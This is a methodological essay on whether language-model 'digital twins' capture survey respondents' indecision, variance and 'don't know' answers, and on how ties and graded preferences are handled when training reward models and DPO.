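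Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that across four experiments, synthetic results came within 2.1 points of human results on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on less familiar questions. Synthetic respondents who say "don't know" too rarely could explain part of that difference, because unfamiliar questions tend to attract more "don't know" answers. But a model can also be wrong about which side people take. Reporting the error in the "don't know" share separately from the error in the balance between the sides would show how much each contributes.

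Election forecasts are even less useful for testing whether synthetic polls capture indecision. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with the results of 14 races. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day (both are root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses). This is a fair test of a forecast, but the two-party margin leaves out undecided voters, so a synthetic poll with no undecided voters can score as well as one with 10%.

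### Rare answers and missing options

The models may avoid "don't know" because it expresses indecision, or they may avoid any answer that few people give. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* provides some evidence for the second explanation. On questions that let people select several answers, it highlights options that more than 5% of people selected but the models selected less than 1% of the time. To distinguish between the explanations, a researcher could compare "don't know" with a substantive answer that is equally rare among people. If the models gave the substantive answer at about the human rate but still never said "don't know", the problem would be specific to indecision.

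Rare answers can also disappear at the last step if the program reports only each twin's most likely answer. A model could give each of the 1,500 twins a 3% chance of saying "don't know" and the synthetic poll would still contain no such answers. Anyone with access to the probabilities can check for this problem and avoid retraining the model needlessly. Drawing answers at random according to those probabilities would restore about 45 "don't know" answers, but as with the kidney models' coin flips, they would not necessarily be assigned to the right people.

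Sometimes the prompt rules out "don't know" as an answer. In a 2026 study that simulated the European Social Survey, 332 people had given no substantive answer to a question about responsibility for climate change, and the models gave almost no such answers. But the prompt required the models to choose one of the listed answers, while people interviewed for the survey can say "don't know" without being offered it, and interviewers have a code for that. Because the models were following an instruction that the people never received, this result is much weaker evidence about the models than Verasight's.

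A better test would ask both people and models the same question with and without a "don't know" option. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues did something similar in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), with nine models that are now old, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. They changed survey questions in five ways, one of which was adding a "don't know" option. Across the five, the models generally failed to shift their answers as people do, particularly the models trained on human feedback. Some models also changed their answers when the question contained typos, which didn't significantly affect people's answers.

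Those findings may not hold for current models, but the design is still good. The estate tax question would suit it well, because a model that never said "don't know" would be wrong by more than 38 points instead of 3. The researcher could also check whether the least informed twins changed most between the two versions, as the least informed people did.

### Twins that know too much

Twins can reproduce that last pattern only if they can simulate a lack of knowledge. Saying "don't know" to a factual question is different from having no settled preference, but the two are connected, since people who know little about politics are more likely to say "don't know" when asked for an opinion. A language model's training data usually contains the answer to any factual question a pollster would ask, so the model has to leave that knowledge out to simulate an uninformed person.

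Older models were bad at simulating people's lack of knowledge. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) asked simulated people to estimate obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. With some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the estimates were far too accurate, an error they called "hyper-accuracy distortion". In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in digital twins of real people, built from each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies, and they list "hyper-rationality" among five ways the twins distort human behaviour.

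Excess knowledge can change a twin's opinions as well as its test scores. Many of the people who supported the Monetary Control Act apparently guessed from its name that it would fight inflation. A twin that knows the Act was about banking might oppose it, or support it for a reason no respondent had. Telling the model to act uninformed would not necessarily help, because it would still have to predict whether a particular respondent would guess and, if so, what.

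A researcher also cannot calibrate the ignorance of digital twins from the share of correct answers alone. Suppose that on a question with four options, 40% of people know the answer, 30% guess and 30% say "don't know". About 47.5% will be right. If 30% of the twins know the answer and the other 70% guess, about 47.5% will also be right, but none will say "don't know". Tuning the twins to match the human score could produce either pattern.

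In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns tried to make the twins more accurate by switching to GPT-5, having it reason step by step before answering, and adding data on each person's voter turnout and one of their attitudes. These changes did not reliably improve accuracy, and the extra data sometimes reduced it. There is little reason to expect such data to help predict indecision in particular. Knowing a person's attitudes reduces the model's uncertainty about which side she would take if she took one, but she may not take one. Her record of "don't know" answers in earlier surveys would be more relevant, if the pollster kept it.

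Kennedy and colleagues found that models performed much worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. If party and race pull such a person towards opposite answers, she may be more likely than most to feel torn, and a model that relies on group stereotypes has no good basis for predicting her answer. This link to indecision is a conjecture, because the models' poor performance could come entirely from picking the wrong side rather than from missing "don't know" answers.

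### Neutral answers and refusals

Models do sometimes stay neutral or fail to choose an answer. Some of the small Mistral models that Mahajan and colleagues tested were neutral on nearly every moral dilemma. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave models a popular political quiz that accepts only four degrees of agreement or disagreement. The models often chose none of the four unless the prompt forced them to, and their answers then depended on how it forced them.

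Language models can express indecision, but whether they do seems to depend heavily on whose opinion the prompt asks for. Developers often train chatbots to avoid taking political sides, which would make a model reluctant to give its own view. The same model can give a definite answer when asked what a 60-year-old Republican from Ohio thinks, because it doesn't appear to endorse that answer. This explanation fits the results, but the studies used different models and questions. Testing it would require asking one model the same questions with and without a persona, with "don't know" available both times.

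If the explanation is right, a simulated respondent's refusal reveals nothing about the person. Suppose a model refuses to answer for 45 of the 1,500 twins because the question mentions a sensitive subject. A researcher who codes the refusals as "don't know" will match the human rate of 3%, although the model has not identified a single undecided person. If the researcher instead repeats each prompt until the model picks a side, the rate will be zero, and any real indecision will be lost along with the refusals. Coding refusals, neutral answers and "don't know" separately avoids both errors.

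## Whether simulated respondents vary as people do

People with the same profile disagree with each other, and some would answer differently next week. A synthetic sample can lack this variation even if its "don't know" rate is right, because everyone with the same profile may give the same answer. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much of the variation remains when a language model answers in people's place.

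### One simulated respondent for each real one

Suchecki and Florès drew 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They turned each person into a persona of 31 facts: the country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and the person's own ratings of how much 21 values matter, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then played each persona and answered 15 attitude questions that the real person had already answered in the survey. The questions were put to the models one at a time, with no record of earlier answers. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so the findings go against that commercial interest.

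To see how strongly the persona determines the answers, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts answers from the 31 facts, once for the real people and once for each model, and tested it on respondents it had not been fitted to. The share of the variance that it predicts is R². But a high R² means less if the answers hardly vary in the first place, so they also put everything on the scale of human variance:

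persona-explained variance = R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

If a model's answers vary half as much as people's and the persona predicts 80% of that, the result is 0.4.

| Average over 15 questions, human variance = 1 | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
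| Left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

The persona accounts for about three times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and more than twice as much in GPT-5-mini's. The remaining variance, which reflects differences between people who share the same 31 facts, is about a third of its human size in one model and less than a fifth in the other.

This stronger dependence on the persona doesn't make the answers more accurate. Their correlation with the matched person's answers is only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The regression fitted to real people's answers reaches 0.44 using the same 31 facts, so the personas contain usable information that the models don't use or use incorrectly.

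The models made opposite errors on two questions, which the averages don't show. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona-explained variance was 1.22 in both models, more than the total variance among people. GPT-5-mini relied mostly on one fact, the person's rating of following rules, so it exaggerated the difference between people who rated it differently. On interest in politics, nearly all the models' answers were the same. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of the personas, compared with 33.2% of the people. A fifth of the people answered "not at all interested", but the models gave that answer only 0.1% of the time. Underrepresenting this group is a problem in a study of indecision, because people who don't follow politics probably have fewer settled opinions about it.

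The models' answers to different questions were also more strongly correlated than people's. Suchecki and Florès summarised this with a number that would be 15 if answers to the 15 questions were all uncorrelated and 1 if they were all perfectly correlated. It was 9.67 for people and a little over 5 for each model. The simulated population therefore probably contains fewer people with unusual combinations of views, such as a strong belief in both obedience and open borders. Such people might well feel torn on a question that involves both, though the study didn't test this.

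In a further experiment, the researchers withheld the three facts that mattered most to GPT-5-mini's answers on each question. The answers became less scattered, with the share of the most common answer rising from 45% to 55%. Nothing in the model's output indicated that information was missing.

### What the missing variation consists of

If ambivalence makes people's answers unstable, the effect is somewhere in the human leftover of 0.808. But that leftover mixes at least three things:

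- Stable individual differences that the persona leaves out. Someone may distrust strangers because of a burglary ten years ago, and would say so in every interview.
- Measurement error, such as a misheard question or a slip in recording the answer.
- Real wavering, where different considerations come to mind on different days.

Each person answered each question only once, so the survey can't separate stable differences between people from ambivalence within a person. The study shows that the models' answers vary less than people's, but it doesn't directly show that the models lose ambivalence. If every person would have repeated every answer exactly, all the missing variation would be stable differences between people.

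Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for each of 1,000 personas. All three answers were identical in 57.9% of cases. The variation between runs was 0.098 on the human scale, 12% of the 0.808 that the persona leaves unexplained in people. They conclude that repeating the questions does not recover the missing differences between individuals, which seems right.

For a question about indecision, though, the 12% is the wrong comparison. The human counterpart of variation between runs is variation between interviews, which is only part of the 0.808. How large a part depends on the reliability of people's answers, meaning the share of their variance that would recur in a second interview. The researchers had no measurement of this, so they tried a range of values in another part of their analysis. The same values give very different pictures of wavering:

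| Assumed reliability of people's answers | Variance that changes between interviews | GPT-5-mini's variation between runs, as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 98% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 20% |

So GPT-5-mini's answers may vary about as much as people's do, or only a fifth as much. Even if the overall amount is right, they could vary on different topics than people's do. The model's answers varied most on loyalty to leaders and least on life satisfaction, and nobody knows whether these 14,000 people's answers would have followed the same pattern.

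However, unreliable human answers can't explain the main result. Noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variance in a typical human answer for the persona to predict people's answers as well as it predicts GPT-5-mini's.

These variances exclude missing answers, which have no position on the scale. About 11% of the sample gave no usable answer to at least one of the 15 questions.

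A second study, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), found too little variation in many more models. It used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work. The researchers had 31 language models answer as 30 of these employees, 20 times per person. They measured the spread of the answers by entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same. The median for the models was 0.32, about the entropy of a 90/10 split between two answers. The answers of other employees had an entropy of 1.36, equivalent to an even split among nearly four answers.

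That comparison again sets one simulated person against many real ones, but it is informative here because the personas barely help predict an employee's answers. They described each employee's age, job, education and so on, and a regression on these facts predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than the answer frequencies of other employees did. A model given only a persona should therefore be almost as unsure about that employee as about any other, and its 20 draws should vary almost as much as the answers of the whole workforce. Instead, all 31 models were far too confident, and the pooled answers for the whole group predicted a given employee's answers better than the ones the model had produced for that employee. The models failed to represent estimation uncertainty, which would be a failure even if no employee ever wavered.

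### Three ways to get percentages out of a model

A simulated respondent is well calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies among people. If a model gives a set of personas a 70% probability of choosing the bus line, about 70% of the people they describe should choose it. Researchers often measure the error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The distance between a 70/30 split and a 50/50 split is 0.20.

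There are three common ways to obtain the probabilities:

- Sampling. The researcher asks for an answer many times, or once for each of many personas, and counts.
- Token probabilities. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next one. If the answers have letters, the researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on.
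- Stated percentages. The prompt asks the model to write down what share of people would give each answer.

The three give very different results. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first tested cases where the prompt includes the right percentages. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and ran the prompt 200 times. It answered A every time. When they told it to split its answers 50/50 between the first and last of five options, it always gave the first. But when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, it gave the correct percentages.

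Raising the temperature does not help much. In some cases the model's preference for its top answer was so strong that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2.

The same thing happened with real survey questions. Jang and colleagues took 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys and had GPT-4o answer each as 100 different personas. The average distance from the human results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model to state the percentages directly, without personas. They also had five personas answer 20 of the questions 50 times each, and the answer never changed in 57% of the persona-question pairs. Using personas based on the people who had actually answered each question did not reduce the error, so a poor choice of personas wasn't the cause.

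For applications that need an answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues propose varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36 and brought the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real one. The method is useful for group results, but a simulated person who changes answers because the options were reordered isn't doing so for the reasons an ambivalent person would.

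Token probabilities have much the same problem as sampling, because samples are drawn from them. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared token probabilities with stated percentages on the World Values Survey, using three open models. On their measure of spread, human answers averaged 0.77, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87 and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. On 37% of the questions, the two methods gave different most likely answers. So a pollster could publish stated percentages that put the library ahead when the same model, asked to answer as a resident, would choose the bus.

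Liu and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the model's token probabilities and its stated percentages. Suppose the token probabilities are 90% bus and 10% library, while the stated percentages are 45% and 55%. Giving the token probabilities a weight of 0.2 puts the bus at 54% (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 45), which keeps the model's actual answer in first place and stays close to the stated percentages. The averaging does not change how the model answers. Across six models and three surveys, it raised agreement with the model's top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but slightly increased the distance from human opinion, from 0.288 to 0.338.

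The largest comparison also favours stated percentages. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of getting answers from ten open models, using 32 million simulated responses to political surveys from the US and Germany. They had the models state percentages for each persona separately and averaged them within groups such as women or residents of one state. Compared with reading the probabilities of the first token, this reduced the distance from the real distribution by 0.2 to 0.3 on German vote choice, but made no clear difference on the 2016 US election. Having a model reason before answering did not consistently help.

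However, a model that states nearly even percentages will score well on any population whose answers are nearly evenly divided, whatever the reason for the division. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely one model's stated percentages matched their people's answers, without telling the model which country to consider. Mongolia came second, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread nearly evenly over the options, and so were the model's percentages.

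A model can also produce good percentages without simulating any people. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, studied questions that let people tick several answers. Panels of up to 500 simulated respondents missed the published shares by 12.4 percentage points on average. When asked directly for the national percentages, without personas, the same models missed by 6.3 points and did better in all nine comparisons. Many answer options received no responses from the panels. In two of five models, no simulated American had been to an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. When Doudkin asked each persona for probabilities instead, no option was empty and the error fell to 5.3 points. Personas can therefore be useful, but a close match with a published poll can't show that a model has simulated the people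 in it.

### Base models and post-trained models

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text written by all sorts of people. They then post-train it to follow instructions and respond as one helpful assistant.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one test, each model answered in its own words as a member of a group, such as Republicans or Protestants, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. In the other, the models stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers.

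| | Base, sampled | Post-trained, sampled | Base, stated | Post-trained, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were clearly better at producing answers one at a time, and post-trained models were usually better at stating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on stated percentages, had the best score, 0.142.

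Despite their advantage, the base models' sampled answers were hardly better by this measure than an even split, which gives each of the four options 25% and has an error of 0.271. Two other results suggest that their variation isn't just noise. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, they beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. They were also better than the post-trained models at reproducing which groups are close to each other and which are far apart, although they shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models roughly doubled those differences, much as the two models in the European study exaggerated the effect of certain values.

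Jang and colleagues have the best evidence that post-training causes the loss. They tested OLMo 2 after each stage of training, on simple targets such as a fair coin. The average distance from the target was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Additional training does not always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on a great deal of additional text, mostly code, was no worse than its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-trained version of the same model scored 0.54.

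They suggest this happens because training usually rewards a single best answer, so a model scores best by repeating it. Rewarding a whole set of answers could favour the right mixture instead, but they haven't tried it. It is also uncertain how far these results apply to the strongest current models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

### What calibration can restore

Several methods use human data to correct the percentages. The simplest adjusts the average. On a typical question in the European study, the average simulated answer was about half a human standard deviation from the average real one. A researcher who knows the real average can subtract this difference from every simulated answer. This corrects the sample's average but leaves the correlations with the matched people at 0.28 and 0.26, because shifting every answer by the same amount doesn't affect a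 correlation.

A more ambitious method is to fine-tune a model on survey results. If 55% of renters in a survey want the bus, training moves the model's probability of answering "bus" for renters towards 55%, instead of rewarding one correct answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite two studies in which fine-tuning on survey data brought a model's distributions of answers closer to those of human groups. They also cite a study by Kim and Lee, in which a model fine-tuned on the US General Social Survey was good at filling in answers that particular people had skipped, but less good at predicting answers to questions that were never in the survey.

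Fine-tuning on group percentages restores the spread of answers within a group. It can't restore anyone's indecision, because the training target is the same for renters who are divided 55 to 45 as for renters who are all torn and lean slightly towards the bus.

A small human sample can also correct a model without retraining it. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this on 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for each answer instead of text. Used directly, these probabilities predicted the answers of 100 employees between 6 and 55% worse than the answer frequencies of 163 other employees did. The researchers then mixed the two:

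corrected probability = w × model's probability + (1 − w) × frequency among the 163 people

They chose w, the weight given to the model's prediction, by testing which value worked best on other respondents, and it fell between 0.05 and 0.25. With w = 0.1, for example, a model's 80% and a human frequency of 50% combine to give 53%. The corrected predictions ranged from 0.5% worse to 0.9% better than the human frequencies alone. The correction therefore restored the population's distribution, but nearly all of that distribution came from the 163 people, and the model added almost no information about individuals.

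Doudkin reports that measuring the model's error in some demographic groups can also help to correct others, but treats this result as exploratory.

Drawing individual answers from corrected percentages can also distort how a respondent's answers relate to each other. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew answers at random from the decision models' probabilities, the spread of answers to each question came close to the human spread. But they drew each answer separately, so the correlations between questions became less realistic in every model, and half of the models lost more than half of their score on this measure. A simulated employee could be enthusiastic about work on one question and worn out by it on the next purely by chance, and an analyst looking for mixed feelings might count that employee as ambivalent.

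### An exact match with no undecided people

Suppose a town of 1,000 residents splits exactly 50/50 between the bus and the library. In a synthetic poll of 1,000 personas, 500 always answer "bus" and 500 always answer "library", so the poll matches the town's split with zero error. If the simulated renters and homeowners each split evenly too, as in the real town, the error is also zero within those groups.

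To see what the match leaves open, let p be the chance that a particular resident says "bus" in any one interview. With "bus" counted as 1 and "library" as 0, the variance of the answers has two parts:

total variance = variance of p between residents + average of p × (1 − p)

The second part is variation within each person, and the share of residents who change their answer between two interviews is exactly twice as large. The divided town and the torn town have the same total, and so does a town where everybody merely leans one way:

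| Residents | Say "bus" | Variance between people | Variance within people | Change their answer next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All certain, half on each side | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| All lean, half each way, and give their favoured answer 85% of the time | 50% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 26% |
| All torn | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |

The synthetic poll reproduces the divided town, where residents have firm but opposing preferences. If the real town is the torn one, where each resident is undecided, no resident resembles the persona that stands for them, and comparing the poll's percentages with the town's won't reveal the mismatch. Having the model state a probability for each persona doesn't settle which town is real, because a 50% chance of choosing the bus could mean either that the resident is torn or that an outsider can't guess which option the resident firmly prefers.

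Researchers could detect the difference by interviewing the same people repeatedly and putting the same questions to their simulated counterparts equally often. Two interviews would tell these three towns apart, but not the town where everybody leans from one where half the residents flip coins and half never waver. If opinion is evenly balanced, a third interview doesn't help either, because the share of people who give the same answer all three times is practically the same in both towns. After four interviews, about 19% of people in the half-and-half town would have given each answer twice, compared with about 9 or 10% where everybody leans. A panel study therefore needs at least four rounds and a fairly large sample to show who is torn, and not just how much wavering there is in total.

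The interviews should also ask people how torn they feel. If the changes in answers come mostly from people who report feeling torn, they probably reflect real wavering rather than recording errors. A good simulation would then have to vary for the same people on the same questions. Some of the human data already exist for kidney allocation. Boerstler and colleagues' participants judged the same pairs of patients repeatedly, so a researcher could build a persona for each participant and compare the persona's reversals with the participant's.

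Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe a project in which Park and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans and judged their answers against how consistently each person repeated their own. This is a sensible standard for accuracy, since nobody should expect a model to predict a person better than the person does, but it doesn't reward realistic wavering. Someone who gives her favoured answer 85% of the time will agree with her own earlier answer about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A simulation that wavers just as she does will also agree with her about 75% of the time, while one that always gives her favoured answer will agree 85% of the time. Accuracy alone therefore favours the simulation that leaves out her indecision, so the comparison also has to include how often the person and the simulation change their answers.

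## Ties in the comparisons that train reward models

An annotator who compares replies for a reward model can be as undecided as a survey respondent. The replies may seem equally good to her, or one may be accurate but dull and the other lively but slightly wrong. What the model learns from her then depends on which answers the developer lets her give and how the developer handles those that don't favor either reply.

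### What annotators can answer

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A person could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that she couldn't compare them. Equally good clips entered the database as half a vote each, and clips that people couldn't compare did not enter it at all. The interface therefore separated indifference from something like incomparability, but only indifference reached the reward model. (Some people may have been unable to compare two clips simply because they couldn't tell what the robot was doing.)

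Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, collected about 21,500 comparisons for a model that answers questions by searching the web. Annotators could answer "equally good", which the researchers counted as 50% for each reply. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the developers of Llama 3 discarded close calls. Annotators graded their preferences on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and the developers trained only on the top two.

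In other datasets, annotators can't call a tie. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether one reply was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and scored the answers from −3 to 3 with no zero. Annotators could also mark a pair as not worth comparing because both replies were too bad. The researchers wanted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look more closely at small differences, much as Krosnick's group advised pollsters to leave out "don't know".

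Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three scores that were closest together, dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart (10% of tasks), and rounded the average. Although judges could not choose a tie, 22% of the remaining pairs had a rounded average of zero, which is a tie, and the researchers excluded these from training too.

These zeros record mild disagreement between annotators. No annotator could give a zero, and the three scores had to lie within two points of each other, so they could combine to give a zero only if two people found one reply slightly better and the third found the other slightly better. The dataset has no record of anyone who thought the replies were equal.

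Such people might not end up among the zeros. Suppose that every annotator finds two replies equally good and picks one of the "slightly better" answers at random. Three annotators will split two to one 75% of the time, which gives a zero, but the other 25% of the time the dataset records a unanimous preference. Adding annotators makes the tie harder to detect. With four, the chance of a recorded unanimous preference rises to 62.5%, and with five it reaches 100%, because at least three of the five must pick the same reply and the procedure ignores the others.

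This weakens one of the arguments for forcing a choice. Annotators also rated each reply separately, and when two replies had the same helpfulness rating, the comparison still produced a winner 45.5% of the time. Random picks would also have produced a winner in between 25% and 100% of those pairs, depending on the number of annotators. Comparisons may pick up finer differences than ratings do, as Wang and colleagues infer from the 45.5% figure, but that figure is not enough to show it. Similarly, the filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.878 (where 1 is perfect), but part of that rise comes from removing the pairs on which people had no clear common preference.

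In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same scale for more than 40,000 pairs. They published the pairs that averaged zero but did not train on them. They found that one vendor's annotators most often called a reply "better", while another vendor's more often chose "slightly better". The first vendor may have taught its annotators to give stronger judgments. But the two groups worked on different material, and the second group's prompts may have been easier, which would make the replies more alike.

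### Dropping, splitting or modelling a tie

Suppose that, of 100 annotators comparing replies A and B, 25 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 60 call it a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 25 of 40 comparisons and its Bradley–Terry score is ln(25/15) = 0.51 above B's. If the developer splits the ties evenly, A has 55 votes to B's 45, and the gap is ln(55/45) = 0.20. Labelling each tie 50%, as in WebGPT, has the same effect as splitting.

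Either way, the 60 ties have disappeared, and neither method matched what people did under forced choice in the kidney experiment.

Two old extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind both. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold:

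P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + ν × exp(r(B)))

The formula for B is the same with the replies swapped, and the remaining probability is the probability of a tie. The parameter ν is 1 when there are no ties and grows with the threshold.

Davidson (1970) wanted the odds between A and B to depend only on their scores, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This gives

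P(A preferred) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + ν × √(exp(r(A)) × exp(r(B))))

P(tie) = ν × √(exp(r(A)) × exp(r(B))) / (the same denominator)

Both models can reproduce the example exactly. In Davidson's model, the odds of 25 to 15 give a score gap of 0.51, and the tie parameter ν is 60/√(25 × 15) = 3.10. (Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this formula has ν, so their value would be 1.55.) In the Rao–Kupper model, the gap is 0.32 and the parameter is 4.12. The last three columns of the table show how often each fitted model predicts a tie between other replies at different score gaps.

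| | Gap between A and B | Tie parameter | Ties at a gap of 0 | Ties at a gap of 2 | Ties at a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 0.51 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ties split | 0.20 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.32 | 4.12 | 61% | 33% | 7% |
| Davidson | 0.51 | 3.10 | 61% | 50% | 29% |

With a single pair of replies, Davidson's model gives the same gap between their scores as dropping the ties would. With many pairs, ties affect the scores because all the pairs share one tie parameter, so frequent ties between two replies suggest that their scores are close.

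In both models, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal and becomes less likely as they move apart. This describes indifference reasonably well, but it leaves out people who decline to choose for other reasons, such as those McElfresh and colleagues tried to model for coin flips.

The Rao–Kupper model can accommodate a little incomparability. If its threshold is wide enough, it can fit the answers of the resident who prefers the improved library plan to the original but ranks neither above nor below the bus. It does this by placing the bus between the two library plans. But after a second improvement, as noticeable to her as the first, the model would have to put the library clearly ahead of the bus. If the two projects are incomparable for her, she might still rank neither above the other.

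### Training on ties

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO gives each reply an implicit score that depends on how much more probable training has made it, then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between two replies' scores.

In the translation experiments, the researchers had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When the researchers added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, the trained model's translations got worse. A similar experiment on summaries had the same result, which helps explain why developers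 discard ties. When either tie model replaced Bradley–Terry, adding the ties did not cause this decline, and the trained model also stayed closer to the original model.

The benefit was clearer in a test of whether trained models could recognise ties. On new translation pairs, judged by the Rao–Kupper formula, a model trained only on clear pairs correctly identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. The model trained on clear pairs and ties with the Rao–Kupper formula identified fewer of the clear pairs, 75%, but many more of the ties, 72%.

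Liu and colleagues use a simpler method that converts each annotator's answer to a number from 0 to 1. A win for A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5, and "A is slightly better" as a number in between, such as 0.75. They assume that the average of these numbers across annotators equals the share of the population that prefers A. To make this assumption more likely to hold, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that reply.

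Under that instruction, an annotator who strongly prefers a reply but expects a quarter of people to dislike it should answer "slightly better", and one who is torn should report a clear preference if she thinks most people have one. The resulting labels might predict the population's preferences well, but they would no longer record how settled each annotator's own preference was.

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced human labels with labels derived from a large reward model's probabilities. If the model gave reply A an 80% chance of winning, they labelled the pair a tie 40% of the time and a win for A 60% of the time, which averages 0.8, counting a tie as half a win. They then trained two small models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of reply pairs with a known better reply. Allowing ties instead of always labelling one reply the winner raised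 accuracy from 76.7% to 80.2% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. Using five grades instead of three added less than a percentage point.

A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs fixed at 32,768. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no steady trend between 0% and 75% ties, and fell to about chance or below when every pair was a tie. Including some ties improved the models' probabilities much more. The two models trained without ties picked the right winner more than 92% of the time on data like their training data, but they were far too sure of their choices, scoring 1.04 and 6.48 on a measure of error where answering 50% every time scores 0.69. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the scores fell to 0.33 and 0.60.

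All the ties in these experiments came from an automatic measure or another model, not from people who couldn't decide. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), language models labelled the ties by answering yes or no when asked whether two replies were equally good. The experiments show that training can use ties that mean "nearly equal". Human ties might be less useful, because they can also mean that the annotator was torn or wasn't paying attention.

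### Training on graded preferences

Graded answers preserve some of what a forced choice loses, since an annotator can report barely preferring a reply. Developers have often set the meaning of the grades by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Llama 2 tried requiring an extra gap between the replies' scores of 3 points for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and none for "negligibly better". Another method treats the grades as probabilities, for example from 95% down to 65%.

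Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data. In their model, a score gap near zero most likely produces the middle grade, a somewhat larger gap produces "slightly better", and so on. With only one boundary on each side, their model would be the Rao–Kupper model. On 448 new pairs, their seven-grade model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When they fitted boundaries to reward models already trained in other ways, the best one predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time.

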